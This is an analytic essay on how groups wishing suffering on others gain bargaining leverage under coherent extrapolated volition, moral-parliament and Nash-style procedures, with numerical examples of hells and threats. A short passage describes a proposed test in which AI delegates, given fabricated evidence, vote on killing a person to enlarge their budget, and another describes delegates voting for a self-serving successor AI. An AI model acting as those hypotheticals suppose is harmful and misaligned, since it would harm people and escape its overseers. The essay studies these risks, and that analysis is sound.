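# How punitive factions gain leverage when many people's values are combined by bargaining or a moral parliament

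## Punitive wishes and the outcome if talks fail

Some proposals for what a very powerful AI should do combine the values of many people by negotiation. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. One version of CEV settles disagreements with a moral parliament, in which delegates for different values bargain and vote. Other proposals borrow from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with conflicting interests divide the gains from agreement. All of these proposals have to deal with people who want certain others to suffer as an end in itself. How much such people can get from the negotiation depends heavily on what the procedure assumes will happen if the parties don't agree.

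### Why negotiate at all

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, argues against AI builders simply writing in their own values. Part of the case is that people who impose their favourite future on everyone else are being jerks, and asking what everyone would want is about the least jerkish alternative. The entry also makes a political argument. Suppose Alice and Bob each want the AI to have their own values. Alice can win Carol over only by persuading her that Alice's considered values are closer to Carol's than Bob's are, and once people argue on those terms, they may as well agree to count everybody. They can agree to this before anyone knows the result, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it. Agreeing also avoids a fight over who gets to rule the world.

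Counting everyone's values does not settle what the AI should do when people disagree. Majority voting is one way to decide, but it ignores how much each person cares. In Arbital's example, if most people would get little out of hurting animals, a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to use its limited influence on that one question and win. In *tylermjohn's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, tylermjohn makes the general case, asking for a "bargain solver" that would preserve the strength of people's preferences and give everyone as much of what they want as possible.

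Equal weights are also disputable. A commenter on the Arbital page lists several rivals, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. The commenter's harder objection is that if the point of giving people a say is to stop them fighting over the AI, each should get just enough influence to have no reason to defect, and equal shares would leave researchers, investors and regulators with far less than they have now. Whether or not that is a good way to set the weights, it is true that what people can expect from a deal depends a lot on what they could get, or do, without one.

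### What counts as punitive

Most people approve of punishment, usually for mixed reasons. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) separates them. A judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to commit violent crimes and has enough money to live on without stealing. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice and have him filmed regularly in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is suffering. This would protect the public and deter other offenders as well as prison would. Many people still feel that the sentence would be unjust, and their remaining wish to see him suffer is a wish for suffering as an end in itself.

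Retributivists, the philosophers who defend this intuition, hold that the offender must deserve the punishment and that it must not exceed what is proportionate to the wrong. Michael Moore, a leading retributivist, also allows that other goods can outweigh deserved punishment. Robert Nozick argued that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's pain, while retribution need involve no emotion, or only pleasure at seeing justice done. The motive makes no difference to bargaining, so a *punitive faction* here is any group that wants certain others to suffer as an end in itself, whether it thinks they deserve it or simply hates them. Proportion matters more, because other people have far more to fear from a wish to see every heretic in endless torment than from a wish to see a few murderers in prison for some years.

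Some people express extreme punitive wishes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which 1,084 of 3,082 respondents met the inclusion criteria. Among those 1,084, 11 to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length for the worst people's pain, and also thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Answers to abstract questions from online samples are weak evidence of what anyone would actually do.

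### Putting numbers on wishes

Working out a bargain requires knowing how strongly each party wants each outcome, including uncertain ones. A *utility function* records this by giving every outcome a number. A person prefers the outcome with the higher number, and between gambles prefers the one with the higher *expected utility*, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results.

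A person's utilities represent their choices between gambles. Take someone for whom the best future is worth +1, an empty future 0 and a certain hell −100. This person would be indifferent between an empty future for certain and a gamble with 100 chances in 101 of the best future and one chance in 101 of the hell, because 100/101 × 1 + 1/101 × (−100) = 0. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. In the model in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019), the bargaining parties are moral theories instead of people, no party has a privileged zero point, and there is no standard for comparing one party's units with another's. Whatever zero and unit are chosen for the person in the example, the drop from an empty future to hell is a hundred times as large as the climb from an empty future to the best one.

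Yudkowsky calls this lopsidedness *negative skew*, meaning that a given resource can do a person far more harm than good. In a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, he supposes that an opponent can produce −100 for someone with the same resources a friend would need to produce at most +1. He doesn't argue for the 100-to-1 ratio. Some skew is hard to deny, though. A person without any would be indifferent between an empty future and a fair coin toss between the best future and the worst hell, and presumably few people would accept that toss.

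### Two people and a cake

Ann and Ben can share a cake if they agree how to cut it. Each cares only about how much they eat, so a whole cake is worth 1 and half a cake 0.5. The *disagreement point* is the outcome assumed in bargaining if the parties don't agree. If the cake spoils when Ann and Ben don't agree, the disagreement point is 0 for both, and any cut that gives each of them a slice leaves both better off. A change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off, by their own values, is a *Pareto improvement*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons why the disagreement point is crucial: a deal is considered only if every party does at least as well under it as without a deal, and a party with little to gain from agreeing has a stronger bargaining position.

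If Ann instead keeps half the cake when talks fail, and the other half spoils, she will refuse anything less than half, and only the other half is up for discussion. A simple rule for dividing it is that both should gain the same amount over the disagreement point. With values as simple as these, this rule gives the same division as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Ann ends up with 0.75 of the cake and Ben with 0.25. Ann wants cake no more than before, and her share is larger only because her position without a deal has improved.

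Ann can also do better when Ben's position without a deal gets worse. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023), the forum post behind Yudkowsky's note, used an example of torture on an astronomical scale. A reader suggested that a sadist, cake and spanking would show the same problem. In a two-person version, if talks fail, the cake spoils and Ann spanks Ben. She enjoys this as much as 0.2 of a cake, and he minds it as much as losing 0.6 of one. The disagreement point is now 0.2 for Ann and −0.6 for Ben. Under the equal-gains rule, Ann gets 0.9 of the cake and Ben gets 0.1, so each is 0.7 better off than without a deal, and the spanking never takes place.

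The rule gives Ann ½ + (a + h)/2 of the cake, up to the whole cake, where a is how much she values the spanking and h is how bad it is for Ben. Her pleasure and his pain raise her share at the same rate. If Ben's values have a strong negative skew, almost all of her advantage comes from h, so she hardly needs to enjoy the spanking, as long as she really would do it.

Without her taste for spanking, Ann would have had half the cake. The difference, 0.4 of a cake, is her *leverage*, which is what a faction gets from a procedure with its punitive wish minus what it would get without that wish. Her leverage depends as much on the disagreement point as on the wish. If failed talks meant only that the cake spoils and Ben goes home out of her reach, her taste for spanking would gain her nothing. She could not trade cake for his consent to be spanked, since he would want 0.6 of a cake for something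 worth 0.2 to her.

When two people actually bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen without a deal, but there may be none when a procedure combines values on paper. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that in their setting the theorist has to choose the no-deal outcome. Their candidates include the worst available result for each party, an outside option such as doing nothing, and a lottery in which one party, drawn at random, decides everything. This seemingly technical choice matters a great deal for Ben.

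### Sincere and strategic threats

Ann's threat of spanking is odd because she is not trying to change Ben's behaviour and would be happy to go ahead. A *sincere threat* is harm that a party would inflict anyway because it wants to, while a *strategic threat* is harm that it would inflict only to get others to make concessions to avoid it.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made a closely related distinction in his essay on bargaining. A person who threatens to fight if attacked is only telling others what his incentives are. But a person who threatens to bump a car that does not yield, or to call a costly strike over a few cents, has no incentive to carry out the threat, before or after the event. He has to bind himself, rearrange his incentives, or put on an act. He might pretend to want revenge so much that it outweighs the damage to himself, an option that Schelling thought "most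 readily available to the truly revengeful".

Suppose that Ann finds spanking tiresome and would give up 0.1 of a cake to avoid doing it. If Ben believes that she would do it anyway, the formula with a = −0.1 and h = 0.6 gives her 0.75 of the cake. If he does not believe it, she gets half. If Ann enjoyed spanking, she would not need to convince him, because she would have her own reason to do it.

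An AI that knew what people really wanted could partly repair a bargaining procedure by ignoring anything they would do only for effect. This would remove the spanking Ann finds tiresome from the disagreement point, but not the one she enjoys, because she really wants it. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the people he worries about hold their preference genuinely, not as a negotiating tactic. Deleting cruel wishes would remove such preferences, but it would not stop a party with no cruel wishes from committing itself to a threat. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a role, where a perfectly indifferent party can profit from another's fear.

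Concessions also work differently in the two cases. A strategic threatener that wins the concessions it wanted has no reason to carry out the threat, which would be a waste even by its own values. Threats can still be carried out if the parties misjudge each other. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups with different values could threaten one another and carry out some of those threats, which could leave the future worse than nothing. A sincere threatener wants the harm itself, so it may sometimes prefer the harm to the concessions.

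### What a faction can extract

The simplest thing a punitive faction can gain is more resources, like Ann's extra cake. In his note on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky argues that if the disagreement point is badly chosen, a hostile 1% of the population could demand all resources for its own uses in return for doing no harm, and so "steal the entire future".

A punitive faction can also gain influence over decisions unrelated to its punitive wish. In a parliamentary model, each participant has limited influence to use on what matters most to them, so people who have to use theirs to stay out of hell have less left for everything else. The Arbital entry accepts this loss for people who want to protect animals, on the ground that it is fair for them to use up some negotiating strength if the majority does not care. It seems much less fair when people have to use theirs to protect themselves. A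 procedure based only on how strong preferences are, and not on what they are about, treats both cases the same way.

The agreed outcome can include suffering. In Cederborg's thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics who deserve the worst treatment an AI can devise. The fanatics would trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the procedure makes the heretics take the small chance into account, most of them will agree to the lesser punishment because it is the better bet by their own values. The only limit Cederborg sees on the severity of the lesser punishment is that a clever enough AI must be able to think of something far worse.

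### A hundred people

In an invented example for comparing procedures, a hundred people have an equal say over the whole future. Ninety-nine of them want the same thing, and one wants the other ninety-nine to suffer.

| Use of all resources | Worth to each of the 99 | Worth to the punitive one |
|---|---|---|
| The best future for the 99 | +1 | 0 |
| An empty future | 0 | 0 |
| A hell for the 99 | −100 | 1 |
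| Harmless control by the punitive one | 0 | 0.5 |

Under harmless control, the punitive faction uses the resources as it likes but hurts nobody. It values this half as much as a hell, so it would choose harmless control of everything over any gamble with less than a 50% chance of a hell and nothing otherwise. It values the best future for the others exactly as much as an empty one, so it loses nothing by wrecking their plans, and they can win it over only by offering resources or suffering.

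All values scale with the share of resources used. A hell that takes up 2% of resources is worth 0.02 to the punitive one and −2 to each of the 99, a loss twice as large as all they could gain from the best future. Harmless control of 4% is also worth 0.02 to the punitive one. Compared with the best future on all resources, each of the 99 would lose 2.02 from the small hell (2 from the hell itself and 0.02 from the good future it displaces), but only 0.04 from the harmless control. So there is plenty of room for a deal in which the punitive one takes resources and leaves people alone, and the 99 would give up a lot to get it. The table doesn't show how much they would have to give up, because it has no row for what happens if the hundred fail to agree.

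## The moral parliament and its vote by lottery

If delegates in the moral parliament can't agree, a lottery among their ballots decides. Philosophers devised the parliament to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, not to help a hundred people divide up the future.

### One person, several moral theories

In the blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a person unsure which moral theory is right to imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total happiness in the world, and 90% to egoism would live selfishly most of the time. But the utilitarian delegates could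 give up their say on everything else in return for the one thing they care about most, and the person might then donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that gets things roughly right.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the metaphor into a more definite procedure. The main rival approach scores every option according to every theory, weights the scores by the person's *credence* (degree of belief) in each theory, and picks the option with the highest total. This requires a common scale for the scores of different theories, and there is no widely accepted way to construct one. It also lets theories with enormous stakes dominate the result. Someone with a tiny credence in the view that killing any insect is as bad as killing a person might have to organise their whole life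 around not killing insects. In the parliament, a theory's number of delegates depends only on the person's credence in it, so Newberry and Ord argue that a theory can't gain influence just by assigning enormous importance to more things.

### How the vote works

Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting*.

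The lottery is meant to stop a bare majority from taking everything. Under ordinary voting, a theory with 51 of 100 delegates wins every motion and has no reason to negotiate with the other 49. Suppose that 60 delegates want A, 40 want B, and each side thinks the other's option worthless. If someone proposes C, which both sides find 80% as good as their favourite, the 60 still vote for A under majority rule. Under the lottery they would get A only 60% of the time, which is worth less to them than C for certain. The 40 gain even more by switching, so all 100 vote for C. According to Newberry and Ord, even strong majorities have a reason to make concessions, so that the final lottery "contains no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". The same incentive would lead them to offer a punitive theory concessions in return for changing its vote.

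If the delegates don't negotiate, each votes for their favourite, and the rule amounts to picking one delegate at random and doing what that delegate wants. Voting theorists call this *random dictator*. Sewell (2025), in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions*, recounts a 1976 proof by Allan Gibbard and Hugo Sonnenschein that it is the only voting method of its kind that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, never elects a candidate if everyone prefers a particular other one, and never gives voters a reason to misstate their preferences. In Sewell's experience most voters dislike it, partly because they distrust the draw and partly because it gives minorities a chance of winning. He thinks the second complaint is unreasonable, since everybody should have a fair chance of representation. That complaint seems more reasonable if one of the minorities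 wants to hurt the rest.

Random dictator on its own is proof against strategic threats because nobody gains by misstating their preferences. A ballot matters only if the draw picks it, and then its owner gets exactly what it names, so it is pointless to name something horrible that one doesn't want. But if delegates can trade their votes, an egoist delegate could announce a horrible ballot and offer to change it in return for concessions. Negotiation makes the draw less likely to pick a sincerely punitive ballot, but it also lets delegates benefit from having, or seeming to have, a ballot that others fear.

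Newberry and Ord reject the name "random dictator" for their own rule, because after a round of bargaining the winning ballot may be a vote for a compromise. Delegates still fall back on random dictator when bargaining fails, so the parliament's disagreement point is a *random-dictator baseline*. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong forum discussion, one participant called this a fairly natural choice. Another suggested starting from the worst outcome for each theory, or from a typical person's life, which includes being kind to one's family, giving something to charity, cheating a little on taxes and not murdering anyone. Starting from a typical person's life would leave a punitive theory with very little to offer in bargaining.

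### A lottery that never takes place

In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, but the parliament then takes whichever option got the most votes. The majority still has a reason to compromise, and the person does not have to act at random. Newberry and Ord first describe a real lottery, then suggest the same deception because a real draw will occasionally pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Delegates in an actual parliament would eventually see through the deception, as Newberry and Ord concede, but imaginary delegates know only what the person imagining them decides they know.

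### Kira's Dinner

In Newberry and Ord's running example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% to the view that the welfare of all animals matters, clams included, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least.

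In a parliament of a hundred, the 40 Human Welfare delegates initially favour pork pie, the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates linguine and the 10 Animal Welfare delegates curry. The 20 No Pork delegates don't mind whether Kira eats linguine or curry. Without a deal, pork pie has a 40% chance in a real lottery. If the lottery is only a pretence and the option with the most votes wins, Kira eats pork pie or linguine, depending on how the No Pork delegates vote. Newberry and Ord expect a deal, most plausibly on curry, because 60 delegates strongly object to pork, the Animal Welfare delegates also strongly object to the clams in the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to curry. They present this as a reasonable assessment, since the example doesn't give enough detail for a formal verdict.

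The argument gives no reason for the Human Welfare delegates to agree. They rank curry last of the three dishes, so no lottery over the three can be worse for them than certain curry. If dinner is the only thing on the agenda, they should keep voting for pork pie. They would change their votes only for something in return, such as the other delegates' votes on where Kira goes on holiday. The procedure allows this trade, but it means that the other delegates have to give the Human Welfare delegates something in return for not voting for a dish that the others abhor.

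Delegates in a parliament with a single decision to make have nothing to trade. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described a case with two theories, in which the slightly more probable one rates option A slightly better than B and the other rates A vastly worse. A seems to win, which looks like a bad result. Suggestions included having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, and adding dummy bills that the delegates believe to be real, so that the second theory's delegates have something to trade. Newberry and Ord also see a case for putting all of life's decisions to one grand session, although working out its result would be hopelessly complex. When delegates have more to trade, they can find a compromise more easily, and a feared minority can ask for more.

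### A theory on which wrongdoers must suffer

Suppose the judge sentencing the sick rapist is 95% confident that only people's well-being matters and 5% confident that the man deserves ten years in prison whether or not it does anyone any good. Without negotiation, the lottery gives the man a 95% chance of the tropical island and a 5% chance of ten years in prison, which averages six months. If every month counts alike, the 95 delegates who care only about well-being will accept a certain sentence of up to six months. The other five may take less if they care most that he goes to prison at all. He might then spend a month there because of a theory that the judge thinks is very probably wrong. Some people will find that objectionable, but it's roughly what giving a theory 5% of one's attention should amount to.

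The result is mild because the two theories have similar amounts at stake. The most that delegates will give up to avoid a ballot is the chance that it wins times what they would lose if it did. For the judge, that is 5% of ten years. The numbers are very different if the five delegates have the values of the punitive person in the earlier example, the other 95 have the values of everyone else, and the motion is how to use all resources.

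| Outcome | Worth to the 95 | Worth to the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 95% chance of the best future, 5% chance of a hell | −4.05 | 0.05 |
| The 5 get harmless control of 10% of resources | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The 5 get harmless control of all resources | 0 | 0.5 |

The five won't accept less than 10% of all resources, which they value exactly as much as the lottery. The 95 would rather give up everything than face the lottery. If the five had no wish to hurt anyone, they would value their 5% chance of controlling everything the same as a certain 5% of resources, and nobody would have a reason to offer them more. Their wish to hurt people therefore gives them leverage worth between 5% and 95% of all resources. The exact amount depends on how the delegates bargain, which Newberry and Ord don't specify.

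Their reply to fanaticism, that a theory can't gain influence by raising its own stakes, is correct but doesn't help here. Multiplying all the five delegates' values by a thousand would change nothing in the example, because the five get their influence from the −100 on the other side. The parliament puts no limit on how much influence a theory can gain from how badly another theory rates the outcome it favors.

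Delegates for a retributive theory might also have no use for resources. The other delegates could then offer them only votes on other questions they care about, or the punishment they want. The exchange in Cederborg's example of the fanatics and the heretics involves punishment.

If the lottery is only pretence, the hell should lose by 95 votes to 5. The 95 don't know this, so they give up at least a tenth of everything to prevent something that wouldn't have happened anyway. The pretence can also make things worse if the delegates fail to reach a deal. Suppose the 95 are split between twenty-four slightly different good futures, with none getting more than four votes. The hell would have a 5% chance in a real lottery, but under Bostrom's trick it has the most votes and wins outright. The 95 would have combined their votes if they had known how the parliament really decides, but they believe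 it uses a lottery, where combining votes wouldn't reduce the chance of hell. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought such problems might go away if the parliament held only two-way votes, or used approval voting, where delegates can vote for every option they find acceptable.

### Forbidding threats

Newberry and Ord's paper doesn't discuss blackmail. It comes closest in a footnote about voters who misrepresent their preferences, a problem that Newberry and Ord think one can also stipulate away. But in a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom wrote that he and Ord wanted to stipulate that the delegates "should not engage in blackmail etc." but didn't have a full specification of this.

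In the discussion, Yudkowsky worried that a delegate could threaten to vote against something important so that the others would be desperate to trade for its vote. Someone replied that threats were a special case of a wider problem. They argued that intelligent delegates, especially ones run by a superintelligent AI, would come up with unexpected moves, and that there was no reason to think these would bring the parliament closer to the right answer. The same person proposed replacing the delegates' intelligence with a fixed algorithm for deciding which deals to accept. Someone else suggested decreeing that delegates must "wear their true utility functions on their sleeves".

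This is easier for moral theories than for people. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by the research organisation Rethink Priorities to ways of combining moral views, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's remark that theories are not agents and so can't conceal how they rank the options. A parliament could therefore forbid delegates to vote, or threaten to vote, for anything their theory ranks low, except as part of a compromise. That would stop the egoist's insincere threat to vote for something horrible, but not a punitive delegate's threat, which is sincere.

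The parliament could forbid punitive delegates from accepting anything in exchange for changing their votes. But the same ban would leave the Human Welfare delegates with no reason to give up Kira's pork pie, and this kind of bargaining is the whole reason for having a lottery. The two cases differ in what the delegates want and why, since Kira's pork eaters would be just as happy if no pig had suffered. A rule that relies on this difference has to consider the content of the theories, which no rule about how delegates may negotiate can do. Rethink Priorities' guide raises but doesn't answer the question of whether a bargaining procedure should let worldviews extort one another and, if not, how to prohibit it formally.

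Another participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that two workshops in Boston had found no reliable way to prevent a related problem. If an AI runs on a parliament of values and is about to build a more powerful successor, a coalition of delegates can vote for a successor that represents only itself. One reply pointed out that the delegates' belief in the lottery helps, because delegates who don't yet know which coalitions will form have a reason to agree never to vote for such proposals. Delegates who expect to get little from negotiation might still prefer to try to lock the others out first.

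### Why the danger looked remote

Moral theories seldom prescribe harm to the supporters of other theories. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about lying and about how much to give to charity, but neither side thinks the other deserves to suffer. Even retributivism prescribes only the proportionate suffering of wrongdoers. So in an ordinary person's parliament, few ballots would horrify the other delegates so much that they would concede almost anything to avoid them.

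The person also controls what goes into the parliament. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide which options to put to a vote, and a person deciding about dinner or a career doesn't have an eternal hell among the options. If the person came to doubt a punitive theory, they would lower their credence in it, and it would lose delegates. Some philosophers have offered a reason for such doubt, arguing that people believe in retribution because evolution gave their ancestors a taste for it, whether or not wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention an argument of this type by Isaac Wiegman. If the seats belonged to people instead of theories, a good argument against someone's views wouldn't take away their vote.

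### Parliaments of AI systems

Dale and Saad worry that a powerful AI might meet a clever argument against one of its values, drop the value and do something catastrophic. They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, reasoning that few arguments would mislead all of them at once. The parliament would act only if a high proportion of its members agreed. They suggest testing this by training three copies of the language model GPT-4 to reason like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would show all three fabricated evidence that the human belief that premature death is bad is an evolutionary accident. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact hypothetical, to increase the parliament's budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

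This design has no lottery, so a punitive member can't use the chance of its ballot winning as a threat. It can still withhold its vote when the others need it. Dale and Saad also consider banning debate and deals among members, because deals could lead to collusion or give some members too much influence. The ban would stop members from trading votes, but it would also stop them from agreeing to compromises.

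Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler stay closer to Newberry and Ord. In their "automated parliaments", language models act as delegates for different moral theories, draft answers to a question and rewrite one another's drafts. The delegates believe that proportional chances voting will pick the answer, but the answer with the highest total score wins. Each delegate scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the total weights the scores by credence in each theory. A retributive delegate with a weight of 5% can therefore shift the total by at most 0.05, and a delegate that finds an answer horrifying can only give it a 0. So, at least in the final scoring, one delegate can't gain from another's fear of an outcome. The three researchers tested only the scoring step, by giving Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 scored examples and asking them to score 20 more. The error was 57.3% lower than with a simpler prompt.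 This is some evidence that language models can judge how well an answer fits a moral theory, but it isn't evidence about how they would bargain. Real language models would also be harder to deceive about the voting rule than imaginary delegates, since their training data may include descriptions of the trick.

Rethink Priorities' guide comes with a tool for dividing up a charitable budget, announced in July 2024 in *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller 2024). Users decide how many delegates each worldview gets and choose among several methods of voting and bargaining. When bargaining fails, each worldview spends its own share of the money. This avoids a gamble, and it is a realistic account of what would happen without a deal at a charity with separate departments. According to the guide, worldviews may also agree to drop projects that the others find noxious. For example,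 supporters and opponents of gun control could both give to Oxfam instead of making donations that would cancel out.

The noxious projects in the tool are all charities. In the hell example, dividing the resources would not weaken the punitive delegates. If the five spend their 5% on a hell and the rest goes to the best future, the outcome is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 to the 95 and 0.05 to the five, the same as with the lottery.

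## A parliament of all humanity: the case of coherent extrapolated volition

Parliamentary CEV, the version of coherent extrapolated volition that uses a moral parliament, gives its seats to everyone alive instead of to one person's moral theories, so some seats go to people who want others to suffer.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who hands Fred box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wants. *Extrapolating* Fred's volition means working out what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

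An AI that decided the future of humanity would have to extrapolate much further. Yudkowsky wanted it to work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, had spent longer growing up together, and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act on the wishes that most people shared. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so it should not interfere with those.

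Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure. Its first task would be to determine what people's extrapolated selves would want to replace it with, which might be a different kind of AI or none. Much therefore depends on how the procedure handles disagreement over that decision.

### From coherence to a parliament

The 2004 paper combined people's wishes without a parliament. A wish counted for more if more people shared it, felt it strongly and were clear about it, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to bring it about. In the earlier example of a hundred people, ninety-nine would strongly object to the one who wants a hell for the others, and the AI would not build it. He would also have no bargaining leverage, because nobody would need to make concessions to prevent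 something the AI was not going to do. But the paper gives no formula for weighing strength against numbers. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky set these rules aside as better suited to a finished world than to a starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to replace whatever the programmers had begun with.

Arbital's 2016 entry on CEV illustrates conflicting wishes with two people who want juice and a helper who can bring only one kind. If there is no juice that both like, the helper should flip a coin or do something similar. For serious conflicts, the entry uses Bostrom's parliament, in a single sentence, to let a small group that cares intensely about animals protect them. Animal-rights activists would then have no need to seize control of the AI.

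The entry originally didn't cover what happens when delegates can't agree, but in Bostrom's parliament they expect a lottery, which affects how much they will concede for a vote. Suppose one of the hundred people cares only about animals, and the other 99 value his favourite future no more than an empty one. His ballot has a 1% chance of winning, an expected loss of 0.01 for each of them. If they value hurting animals at less than 0.01, they should give it up in return for his vote. If he is replaced by the person who wants a hell, the chance is still 1%, but a win takes the others from +1 to −100, an expected loss of 1.01 each. They would concede up to 101 times as much for his vote as for the animal lover's.

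The parliament can also fail to protect a minority that has done nothing to frighten anybody. Arbital's entry considers the possibility that 90% of people would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that no minority could offer them enough to stop. As a safeguard, it suggests letting those who contributed to the project reject the result.

### The fanatics and the heretics

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg keeps the parliament but changes what the minority wants. He makes generous assumptions about everything else. Each person has a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated interests. The delegates vote once, on which AI to build next, and they all believe that a lottery among the ballots will decide the result.

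Suppose a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics. Their delegates will vote for the *maximum punishment*, the worst that the AI can do to the heretics, unless they get a better offer, because even a few ballots have some chance of winning a lottery. The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery, so they take that chance seriously. The fanatics prefer a likely *lesser punishment* to an unlikely maximum, so their delegates will vote for the lesser one if the heretics' delegates do too. Each heretic's delegate accepts if a near certainty of the lesser punishment is a better bet than a small chance of the maximum. Almost every ballot then names the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out without ever holding the lottery.

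The lesser punishment can still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for every heretic, designs them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years.

In the example of the hundred, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of the 99. They would accept a guaranteed punishment no worse than that, which is barely worse than an empty future. But suppose the AI can think of an outcome worth −10,000 to them. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and they would accept a punishment almost as bad as the original hell. If the AI can think of an outcome worth −1,000,000, they would accept a punishment worth −9,999. Compared with an outcome that bad, the difference between the lesser punishment and the heretics' own favourite future looks small, so a procedure that weighs how much people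 care offers them little help.

One reader objected that a person's utilities may have a floor, in which case the maximum punishment might not be much worse than the lesser one. Cederborg accepted that the heretics would refuse a lesser punishment that was already close to the worst possible. But the lesser punishment in his example is one a heretic can comprehend, and he expected a clever AI, which would not be limited to such punishments, to find something far worse.

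It is less clear that the heretics would have to agree to anything so bad. Cederborg writes that they can win over the fanatics only if most heretics vote for the lesser punishment, but his assumptions also allow deals that need fewer of their votes. Suppose the one fanatic among the hundred values the maximum punishment at 1 and the lesser one at 0.5, while the others value them at −10,000 and −50. The fanatic's own ballot gives the maximum a 1% chance, which is worth 0.01 to him. If he and two heretics vote for the lesser punishment instead, it has a 3% chance, which is worth 0.015 to him. The other 97 can still vote for the best future. The expected value for each heretic is then 0.97 − 1.5 = −0.53 instead of −99.01. If the option with the most votes wins, as in Bostrom's version, the best future wins by 97 votes to 3 and nobody is punished.

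At the other extreme, all hundred vote for the lesser punishment, and the heretics get −50, which they also prefer to −99.01. The parliament's rules don't determine which deal is reached. Cederborg's argument shows that the heretics would accept a terrible deal if they had no better one, but not that they would end up with it.

He later suggested a variant in which about half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare those who do, provided that the AI punishes the rest severely, and the willing heretics can accept to save themselves. With one fanatic, 50 willing heretics and 49 unwilling ones, the coalition has 51 of 100 votes, enough to win outright if the lottery is only a pretence.

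### Yudkowsky's note and its arithmetic

Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's criticism in a note he added to Arbital's entry in 2023. His claim there that a hostile 1% could demand everything assumes a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth −0.01 to everyone else, as above, so they would do better with an empty future, which is worth 0.

The arithmetic is correct, but the margin is small. If 1% of people are punitive, an empty future is at least as good as the lottery only if hell is at least 99 times as bad as heaven is good. If a share p of people want a hell, and the others value it at −H and heaven at 1, the others would give up at most a share p × (1 + H) of all resources. For p = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to 1.01, slightly more than all resources.

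This is the most the majority would give up. By the same calculation as for the five punitive delegates, the least the punitive one would accept is 2% of the resources, twice what his 1% chance of controlling everything would be worth to him without a punitive wish. His leverage is therefore between 1% and 99% of all resources, and the arithmetic doesn't determine where.

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the faction gets the best possible deal, which would require it to turn down offers that it prefers to the lottery. The faction sincerely wants a hell, so its vote for one is a sincere threat. But it would much rather have half of all resources than a 1% chance of a hell. Turning down half in order to get everything would be a strategic threat, because the faction would be keeping up the danger of a hell only to make the others concede more. A parliament whose delegates can see one another's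 real preferences, and need not believe such refusals, might give the faction far less than everything. The parliament would still have to give the faction twice what it would get if it wished nobody any harm.

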